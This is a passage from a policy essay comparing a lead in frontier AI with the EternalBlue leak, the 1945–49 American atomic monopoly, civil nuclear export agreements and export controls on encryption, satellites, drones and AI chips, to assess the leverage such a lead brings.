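Hegseth could do this because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other vendors. This is a benefit of national capacity, since a government with several frontier developers under its jurisdiction can replace one and can at least threaten to compel it. A government that buys from abroad has much less bargaining power. State control matters less for defending civilian software, because Mozilla could repair its browser without a federal contract.

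### EternalBlue and the risks of a secret capability

Government ownership would remove the dispute over terms of use, but it would not by itself make the country safer. The NSA wholly owned EternalBlue, a hacking tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers over a network. The agency reportedly kept the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the tool a month later, and other states soon used it.

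| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Attack began | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Days after Microsoft's repair | 59 | 105 |
| Country blamed by the United States and Britain | North Korea | Russia |
| Estimated damage worldwide | about $4 billion | more than $10 billion |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and demanded payment. It cost the British health service about £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, destroyed data and spread far beyond that country. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the American companies Merck and FedEx each lost hundreds of millions.

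These totals are rough. The WannaCry figure is an early estimate from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, and the NotPetya figure comes from a White House assessment. NotPetya also spread through stolen passwords, which let it reach computers that had Microsoft's patch, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage.

While the NSA kept the flaw secret, American hospitals and companies were running the same vulnerable Windows as the agency's targets. Former officials have described the intelligence gathered with EternalBlue as exceptionally valuable. They may be right, but the intelligence is secret, so nobody outside the government can weigh it against the damage. Much of that damage was done to people and organisations abroad, so the tool looks better if only American security is counted.

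People who defend keeping some software flaws secret reply that spying and military operations depend on these flaws, and that better disclosure rules can limit the danger. Under US rules, officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to everyone who uses the software. The White House published these rules in November 2017, after both attacks, and they call for a yearly review of the flaws the government keeps secret. Reformers have proposed writing the process into law. A strict duty to warn the manufacturer as soon as an agency suspects a theft would also help.

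Such rules would probably have reduced the harm from EternalBlue. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw several years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable in 2017. But disclosure works only if owners install the patch, and WannaCry's victims had almost two months to do so before the attack. Microsoft had also stopped routinely supporting some older versions of Windows, and released a public patch for those only after the attack had begun.

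Frontier AI strengthens the case for disclosure. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only until someone else finds it, and Mozilla's experience suggests that new models can find in weeks what people had missed for years. A stolen model would also be harder to deal with than a stolen tool such as EternalBlue. Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue used, but whoever held the model could keep looking for others.

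Executive Order 14409 offers the government, including the NSA, up to 30 days with a powerful model before other defenders receive it, but does not require officials to report the flaws they find in that time. The order allows conditions on how the government uses the model, so a developer could make prompt disclosure one of them.

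## What the American atomic monopoly bought

From 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The 49 months between the tests were about twice the longest AI lead that Anthropic thinks is achievable. The NSA also had EternalBlue to itself for years, but in secret. Everyone knew about the bomb, so the United States could try to use it to bargain and to write rules. If a technological lead reliably brings those benefits, the United States should have gained them in these four years.

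### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials had to guess how long the monopoly would last. If the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, the United States could send its soldiers home and rely on a few bombs, but if it needed only five, they had to plan for an opponent that could strike back. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects forecasts ranging from two years to never. Houghton (2014) writes in *(W)Archives* that President Truman leaned towards never.

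| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | autumn 1945 | 1948 | over a year too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | most probably mid-1953 | about 4 years too late |

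Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, knew more than anyone else on this list but made the worst forecast. He had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which he could not cite because it was secret, and he thought little of Soviet engineers. The physicists, who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war, rated them highly.

Gordin gives the physicists only partial credit. Uranium shortages and ruined industry held up the Soviet project more than the physics did, much as Groves expected. But hardly anyone had considered that Stalin could put the bomb ahead of his people's basic needs and take factories from occupied Europe.

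Government forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave Truman mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test.

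The analysts erred mostly by underestimating the Soviet Union's supply of uranium ore. Prewar surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, and the analysts assumed this would limit what it could build. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Distilled calcium is useful for producing uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of it a month. The analysts saw that this suggested two large reactors. They dismissed the idea because the reactors would need more ore than they believed the Soviet Union had, although Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals.

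Espionage helped the Soviet project, though perhaps less than its fame suggests. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin put the useful stolen material at about 1,000 pages. The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory. They reported that the simplest bomb design, which fires one lump of uranium into another, does not work with plutonium, which is much easier to obtain. A plutonium bomb has to crush its core from all sides, as the first Soviet bomb did.

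But the stolen papers were incomplete, and the security chief in charge of the project, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick and had his scientists check everything repeatedly. Much of the rest was public. The US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, and Hiroshima had already proved that a bomb was possible. Gordin thinks that Soviet scientists would probably have succeeded without spies and taken only a little longer. The CIA's analysts gave espionage no weight until at least 1950.

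The United States learned of the test because nobody can be sure a bomb works without exploding one, and an explosion in the open air leaves radioactive dust. American crews filtered that dust from the air over the North Pacific. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) describes how scientists extracted further evidence from rainwater. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know the Americans could detect it. The CIA's director claimed that his agency had not been taken by surprise.

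### Bargaining with a small arsenal

The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Avey lists 2 American warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb.

American war plans assumed more bombs than the country had. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 plan to drop 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and repeat the attack if necessary. The planners had little access to information about the stockpile and assumed they would have at least 100 bombs.

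Avey argues that the monopoly nevertheless restrained Moscow, and the Berlin crisis is his main evidence. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads to the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, and a few days later, on 24 June, they cut the rail and water routes. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. By a British estimate, the Western powers could muster about ten divisions against any Soviet attack, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred more at home.

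Yet Stalin used very little of this power. Soviet forces left the air corridors open and did not jam Western radar, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the flights that were defeating the blockade. They also let food and coal into the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the formation of a West German state.

Avey attributes this caution partly to fear that any war would turn nuclear. A week into the blockade, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Stalin remarked that if his bomb had been ready a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" one on the Soviet Union. But Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war so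 soon after the last one, and the monopoly did not stop them from starting the blockade.

Other historians stress that the bomb won few concessions. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, describes a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, at which US Secretary of State James Byrnes told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov kept refusing American demands over Romania and Bulgaria, and Stalin urged him to show "complete adamancy". The historian Barton Bernstein argued that the bomb made American leaders less inclined to compromise but did not bring the diplomatic gains they had hoped for.

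Historians also interpret the same events differently. In August 1945 Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the north of Hokkaido, Japan's second-largest island. Truman refused, and Stalin called off the landing two days before it was due. Avey counts this as Soviet caution. Radchenko thinks Stalin was protecting the territory the Allies had promised him at Yalta that February, and denies that the bomb frightened him. But he also thinks the bomb gave Truman the confidence to refuse, when only months earlier the War Department had considered letting Soviet troops occupy Hokkaido and even part of Japan's main island. The monopoly could therefore have changed the outcome without frightening Stalin.

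The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like weakness. This fits Soviet behaviour over both Berlin and London. Gordin thinks the Soviet test, which ended the monopoly, encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. If he is right, the monopoly had been holding Stalin back. Radchenko instead emphasises Stalin's new alliance with Communist China and his loss of interest in the Yalta settlement.

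The atomic monopoly helped the United States most clearly in its relations with its allies. Bell notes in *The Foundations of a New World Order* that American forces shrank from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while military spending fell by a factor of about six. The remaining forces could not have defended Western Europe on the ground, but the bomb let the United States promise protection anyway. In April 1949 it signed the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries. The monopoly ended less than five months later, but the alliance still exists.

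The promise was grim because American planners expected the Red Army to overrun Europe before atomic bombing could change the course of the war. It also rested partly on bluff. During the Berlin crisis the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Bell says Washington described them as "atomic capable" when they were not. Avey thinks Moscow probably knew the truth. But the British government had asked for the bombers, so sending them may have reassured Britain more than it frightened Stalin.

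### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into rules. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials who led the work, proposed placing uranium and the most dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. Truman gave the job of presenting a plan to Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman who had advised two earlier presidents. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) records. His plan had four main terms:

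1. An international authority would control atomic development.
2. Every country would have to admit inspectors to its nuclear sites.
3. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto.
4. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, taking each step only after the controls for the previous stage were in place.

Baruch had added the compulsory inspections and sanctions himself, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. Only the United States had any, so the Soviet Union would have given up none. Neither side changed its position for six months. The Americans kept making bombs throughout, according to a history from Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee. The Soviet Union abstained when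 the commission voted on 31 December, and the plan soon failed.

One explanation is that the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, supports this, although Moscow's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The veto can hardly have been decisive, because punishing the Soviet Union for a serious breach would have meant war or something close to it under any voting rules.

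Another explanation is the order of the stages. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. American officials disagreed about the veto, but according to OSTI they never considered concessions on the authority or the stages. With their soldiers going home, they saw the bomb as their main defence against the Soviet army in Europe.

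It is also possible that no terms would have satisfied both governments. The documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. On 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither side would take the risks the other required. This seems the best explanation because it accounts for both American inflexibility about the stages and Soviet inflexibility about the veto.

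The record of the atomic monopoly counts against Anthropic's premise that talks about AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. The monopoly gave Washington little reason to make concessions and gave Stalin a strong reason to build a bomb before accepting any limits. One failed negotiation cannot refute the premise, but later agreements do not support it either. The two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own.

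### Counting nuclear threats

The four-year monopoly saw only a handful of crises, so political scientists have also studied later ones. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that the target change something, such as leaving a territory, whereas a deterrent threat demands only that it refrain from acting. Nuclear-armed states succeeded with 20 per cent of their compellent threats, and other states with 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They reason that a nuclear weapon cannot seize what is in dispute, and that using one would harm the attacker's own interests so much that the target doubts the threat.

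Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same year. He examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which gave him 52 observations of one state facing another. States with the larger arsenal got their way roughly half the time, and states with the smaller one about one time in six. Kroenig argues that these crises are contests in taking risks. The state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

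The results differ mainly because the studies ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state extract a concession, including from a state without them. Kroenig asks whether the side with more warheads does better, and he counts a state that successfully defends its position as a winner. Both studies could be right if nuclear weapons help a state keep what it has but do little to help it take more.

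Each method also has a weakness. Kroenig's 52 observations provide less evidence than 52 separate crises would, because every crisis appears at least twice, once from each side. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only threats that a government made. If weaker countries give way to a nuclear power before it threatens them, the recorded threats will be mostly those against stubborn opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this selection and still found no advantage, but nobody can directly count the threats that were never needed.

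Kroenig's data don't cover the American monopoly, because he includes only cases between two nuclear powers. The distinction between holding what a state already has and taking something new still fits the years before 1949. The Western powers kept their position in Berlin, but Byrnes gained nothing from his threat in London.

### Which features carry over to AI

The US government owned every American atomic bomb, so its allies knew whose promise they were relying on. But companies own the frontier AI models and set terms for their use, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. An American promise to defend an ally with AI would therefore depend on a supplier as well as on the president.

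AI tests are harder to detect than nuclear tests. The Soviet Union could not confirm that its bomb worked without releasing radioactive debris that drifted over the Pacific, whereas a laboratory can test a model inside an ordinary data centre. Companies usually announce new models to attract customers, but a government programme could keep its model secret, and its rivals might learn that they had lost their lead only when someone used the model against them. Forecasting may also be harder. Gordin observes that the secrets now belong to companies, and that people who predict artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work, have not agreed on what they are predicting.

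The closest parallel with AI is the reliance on a scarce material, with advanced chips in place of uranium. Chips may be easier to control than uranium, because a country can find ore in its own territory but has to learn how to make chips. But an analyst who judged China's progress by its legal supply of chips would miss smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and more efficient training methods, much as the CIA missed the ore in the Urals. The Bitterfeld calcium suggests checking such estimates against other inputs, such as electricity, and taking discrepancies seriously.

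The largest difference between the atomic monopoly and a lead in AI is civilian use. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals for international control started from the fact that nuclear energy has both civilian and military uses. But exports of civil reactors came only after the monopoly ended, and the bomb had no customers. AI developers need customers from the start. A government that kept the best models from everyone abroad would cost its companies a great deal of revenue, while each sale gives a rival another chance to distil the model. Civilian demand also gives the leading country a useful product that others want to buy and that it can refuse to sell them, which the atomic monopoly could not provide in the 1940s.

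## Leverage from supplying or withholding a technology

A country that sells something others need can influence its customers by attaching conditions to the sale, watching what they do with the product, or stopping supply. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why only a few states can watch or cut off others on a large scale. Global networks for money and information tend to grow unevenly, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state can gather information at these hubs. It can also deny an adversary access to them, which the paper calls the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs legal authority over the hubs and domestic institutions that can use it.

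"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, compares the internet with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials obtained payment records from SWIFT after the attacks of September 2001, and American pressure helped get Iranian banks disconnected in 2012. American agencies could also collect data from internet companies at home, but they had no comparable legal means of cutting a country off from the internet.

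All three kinds of influence depend on buyers having no good substitute. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as a bargaining advantage "in a contained system", and a system that customers can leave does not contain them. Suppose a product is worth v to a buyer after paying for it, the best alternative is worth a, and switching costs s. The buyer will accept a condition that costs c as long as

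c < v − a + s

For a new customer, s is zero. If the product is worth 10 to the customer and the alternative is worth 2, the supplier can impose conditions that leave the customer up to 8 worse off. A rival product worth 7 lowers that limit to 3, even though the original is still clearly better.

Some technologies are much harder to switch away from than others. A reactor needs fuel and maintenance for 40 or 50 years, so its supplier keeps some leverage over the owner. A chip keeps working after delivery whatever the seller does, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access within minutes.

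### What an American nuclear agreement requires

Civil nuclear exports are a good historical test because the United States began with a near-monopoly, wrote its conditions into law and then lost most of the market. Before an American company can export a reactor or its fuel, the two governments need an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out nine conditions for a customer without nuclear weapons:

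1. International inspection of the supplied material and equipment continues for ever.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no American technology.
3. Nothing supplied goes into a nuclear explosive or serves any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand everything back if the country tests a nuclear explosive or ends its inspection agreement.
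5. The customer passes nothing on to anyone else without American consent.
6. It protects the material against theft.
7. It asks for approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.
8. It asks for approval before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions cover anything it builds with sensitive American technology.

Enrichment and reprocessing get special attention because both can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Some experts want every customer to give them up, a commitment known as the "gold standard", but American law does not require it. The United Arab Emirates accepted it in 2009. Its acceptance is weak evidence of American leverage, because the Emirates had banned both activities in their own law before the negotiations began.

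The president must stop nuclear exports to a country that tests a bomb or seriously breaches its inspection agreement, but can waive this requirement on national security grounds. A 123 agreement therefore combines conditions, monitoring and a threat to cut off supply. Congress has 90 days in session to review each agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress passes a law to block it.

### How the United States lost the market

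President Eisenhower began offering civil nuclear technology abroad in 1953, partly to win over allies and neutral countries. Miller and Volpe (2022), in *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, report that the United States signed agreements with forty countries within a few years and sold fuel at artificially low prices. Its share of the non-communist world's reactor exports was 86 per cent between 1970 and 1973 and had fallen to 39 per cent for 1978 to 1980. Of the 33 exported reactors on which construction began after 2000, Russia and China supplied 19 and the United States four. The four American reactors all went to China, and Westinghouse, their supplier, also agreed to transfer the technology.

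The United States also lost its dominance in nuclear fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014), American government agencies were the non-communist world's only suppliers of enriched uranium until the late 1970s. By 2014 the United States had 7 per cent of world enrichment capacity, in a single plant owned by a European consortium. By 2023 American reactors were getting about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia.

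Strict conditions explain only part of this. American utilities planned 125 new nuclear plants in 1974 and two in 1984, as tighter safety rules raised costs and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned the public against nuclear power. In the mid-1970s the government also ran out of enrichment capacity and could not take on new foreign customers. Congress tightened the export rules in 1978, after India had tested a nuclear device. In 1980 government auditors could not measure the overall effect, but they concluded that the stricter policy was a significant reason American firms had lost reactor contracts in Brazil and Iran to West Germany. Nephew (2020), in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, thinks the later demand for a ban on enrichment did not cause the industry's decline but does make exporting harder.

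### Whether influence disappeared with the sales

In the mid-1970s, American pressure led South Korea to cancel its purchase of a reprocessing plant from France. The United States had threatened to withdraw its support for South Korea's nuclear power programme. But South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so that threat does not fully explain the decision.

The American nuclear industry argues that exports are a national security matter, and in 2013 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, agreed. They reason that a country that buys an American reactor accepts American conditions and then needs American parts and advice for decades. If it buys a Russian reactor instead, Russia sets the conditions and has the decades-long relationship.

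Russia has worked hard to build such relationships. It lent Belarus $10 billion for the country's first nuclear plant and offered Bangladesh a 28-year loan for 90 per cent of the cost of a plant there. It will also take back used fuel, which democratic suppliers refuse to do. Miller and Volpe attribute this success partly to autocracy, because Russian leaders can support their state nuclear company for years without much regard for voters. They point out that the Soviet industry stalled once political reforms in the late 1980s allowed people to protest after the Chernobyl disaster. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on two countries, and Russia's economic collapse in the 1990s would have hurt its nuclear industry under any government.

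Miller and Volpe's explanation of how a supplier could gain leverage is stronger than their evidence of what Russia or China has obtained with it. In June 2020 China's ambassador threatened to withdraw support for Britain's Hinkley Point nuclear plant after Britain reconsidered using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks. Britain banned the equipment the following month anyway.

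In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey challenge the link between American sales and strong non-proliferation rules. They scored 102 American and Russian nuclear agreements on inspections, enrichment and reprocessing, transfers of sensitive technology, and re-export. The American agreements were stricter on the whole, but Russia's, including those in the Middle East, had become much tighter since 2010, just as Russia was competing hardest for customers. They also argue that the influence of the American nuclear industry is hard to separate from that of American power in general, since the two grew together.

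This is good evidence that losing sales to Russia does not automatically mean weaker rules. But it covers only what the agreements require, and a government can sign a strict agreement and enforce it loosely. The data also end in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Saudi Arabia is a more recent test. It had long said it could turn to China or Russia if it did not reach a nuclear deal with the United States, as Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes. The 123 agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 does not ban enrichment or require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access at short notice. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Saudi enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. A separate bilateral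 inspection arrangement would cover only the facilities under the agreement. AGSI expected the deal to come into force in December 2026.

In return, American companies get priority access to the Saudi programme and Washington has no obligation to transfer enrichment technology, according to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). But the concessions on inspections are large. In AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies criticised the deal as "a revolutionary new approach". Nephew had proposed relaxing the demand on enrichment in exchange for better inspections, but this agreement relaxes the demands on both. The availability of Chinese and Russian reactors probably weakened Washington's position, although an administration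 eager for exports might have accepted similar terms without that competition.

Selling civil nuclear technology can also help the buyer build weapons, which the conditions of sale are meant to prevent. Fuhrmann concluded in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Civil projects train engineers and provide equipment that a weapons programme can use. Miller, however, concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes rarely go on to build weapons, partly because they have more to lose from sanctions and are more likely to be caught.

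These findings are compatible, because a government can start a weapons programme after receiving assistance and later stop because it depends on foreign suppliers. The Congressional Research Service found that no country under full IAEA inspection and in good standing had made bomb material in its declared facilities. However, a country could still apply what its engineers learned there in a secret facility.

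### Encryption, satellites and drones

In the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2⁸⁸ times as many for an attacker to try. In 1995 a French researcher used some 120 computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days.

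When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, foreign programmers could still write their own, and much of the mathematics was public. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong algorithms. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. The controls may still have helped American intelligence agencies for several years, because many people use whatever encryption comes with their browser. But they also did lasting damage at home, because many web servers continued to support the weak export keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using those keys.

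Satellites were harder to copy. An American investigation found that satellite companies had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets while examining failed launches. Congress therefore put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons from March 1999. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 per cent in 1996–98 to about 42 per cent in 2002–06. The export rules were only partly responsible, since demand for new satellites also fell when the telecommunications boom ended.

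Thales Alenia dropped the European substitute in 2013, after American officials found that some of its parts did need a US licence. A country can therefore lose much of the market for a finished product and still control important components. By 2013 Congress had allowed the president to relax the rules for most customers, though not for China.

The main restraint on drone exports was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement between supplier countries dating from 1987. Members normally refuse to export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States cited the regime when it turned down requests for armed drones from countries such as Jordan. China, which was not a member, sold those countries its own drones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 10 Chinese drones exported to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to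 13 countries in 2014–18. Turkey, which was a member, also became a major exporter with a drone too small to fall under the regime's strictest rule.

The Chinese substitutes did not always satisfy buyers, and Jordan put its drones up for sale in 2019. But they were good enough to weaken the American position, and in 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the rule so that it could sell more large drones. American restraint kept American weapons out of some wars but did much less to keep out armed drones altogether.

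### Controls on AI chips

Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than encryption software or drones. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. American rules apply to much of this supply chain because it uses American software and equipment, but the United States still needs its allies to cooperate.

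| Date | American decision | Consequence for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China | Designs weaker versions, including the H800 |
| October 2023 | Lowers the performance limits | Loses H800 sales and designs the still weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Stops selling it to China |
| August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 for 15 per cent of the revenue | May sell it again, but Beijing discourages purchases |
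| January 2026 | Considers applications for the H200 case by case | May sell a chip with over six times the H20's processing power |

President Trump had announced the H200 decision in December 2025, saying the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Under the January rule, sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and buyers had to show that they would not use them for military purposes. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. In late February Nvidia said that the US government had approved small quantities of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them. Chinese officials had also been limiting purchases to favour domestic chips.

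Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would immediately add to China's computing power but give the United States little to threaten it with later. Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and take revenue from Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese alternative. That would be a reasonable strategy if China were content to remain dependent, but Beijing has made clear that it wants to replace Nvidia whatever Washington decides. Any H200s it buys in the meantime will keep running for years.

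There is good evidence that the controls have hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. That estimate is not independent, because it came from the department that enforces the controls, but Chinese companies also kept trying to obtain Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic ones fell short. This evidence does not show how far a shortage of compute lengthens the American lead.

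The controls have also had gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Critics often cite the model's strong performance with so few chips as proof that the controls failed, but it is at least as strong evidence that the original limits were too generous.

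A more serious objection is that China can retaliate by restricting supplies that other countries need. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new controls on exporting them. The following month it suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each country controlled something the other could not easily replace, and the United States used some of its leverage from chips to regain access to rare earths.

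So far there is more evidence that chip controls slow China down than that they win concessions from it. The two aims are hard to pursue together, because a government has to keep the controls in place to delay a rival but be willing to lift them to bargain.

### American AI exports and Chinese open-weight models

Washington is trying to gain influence with friendly countries by selling them AI technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. Russia sells nuclear power in a similar way, with a single offer that covers almost everything a newcomer needs.

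A government can attach meaningful conditions when it allows chip sales to friendly countries. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies wanted to build large data centres quickly, and no other supplier could offer comparable chips in such numbers, so the United States had a much stronger bargaining position than it had with reactors.

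Leverage is weaker in AI models, because Chinese developers publish good ones that anyone can download. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025. That figure probably overstates their importance, since automated systems download models repeatedly and it leaves out the hosted services through which most people use AI. But there are other signs of growing use. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on a model from the American company Meta. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has reasons to stress the threat, but DeepSeek's low price is an obvious attraction where incomes are low.

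China has little direct control over people who use its open-weight models. Someone who runs Qwen on a computer in Singapore sends nothing to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. A Chinese company could collect data from people who use its hosted service, or refuse to publish its next model, but existing copies would keep working. China benefits mainly because American companies and officials can demand less from customers who have an alternative.

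American policy can make that alternative more attractive. The export controls that interrupted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 affected even American organisations, and a foreign ministry or bank considering an American model has to allow for the same interruption. A slightly worse open-weight model may then be the safer choice, so using American leverage over one customer can weaken it with many others.

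A supplier of AI models has more leverage over customers with the most demanding work. A company that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do has a strong reason to pay for the best available model and accept the supplier's conditions, while one that wants to translate documents or answer customers' questions can often use a model that is several months behind. The United States can also have some influence over a country's AI when the models are Chinese, because much of the hardware used to run them outside China comes from Nvidia.

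## Who sets the rules: technological lead, market size and expertise

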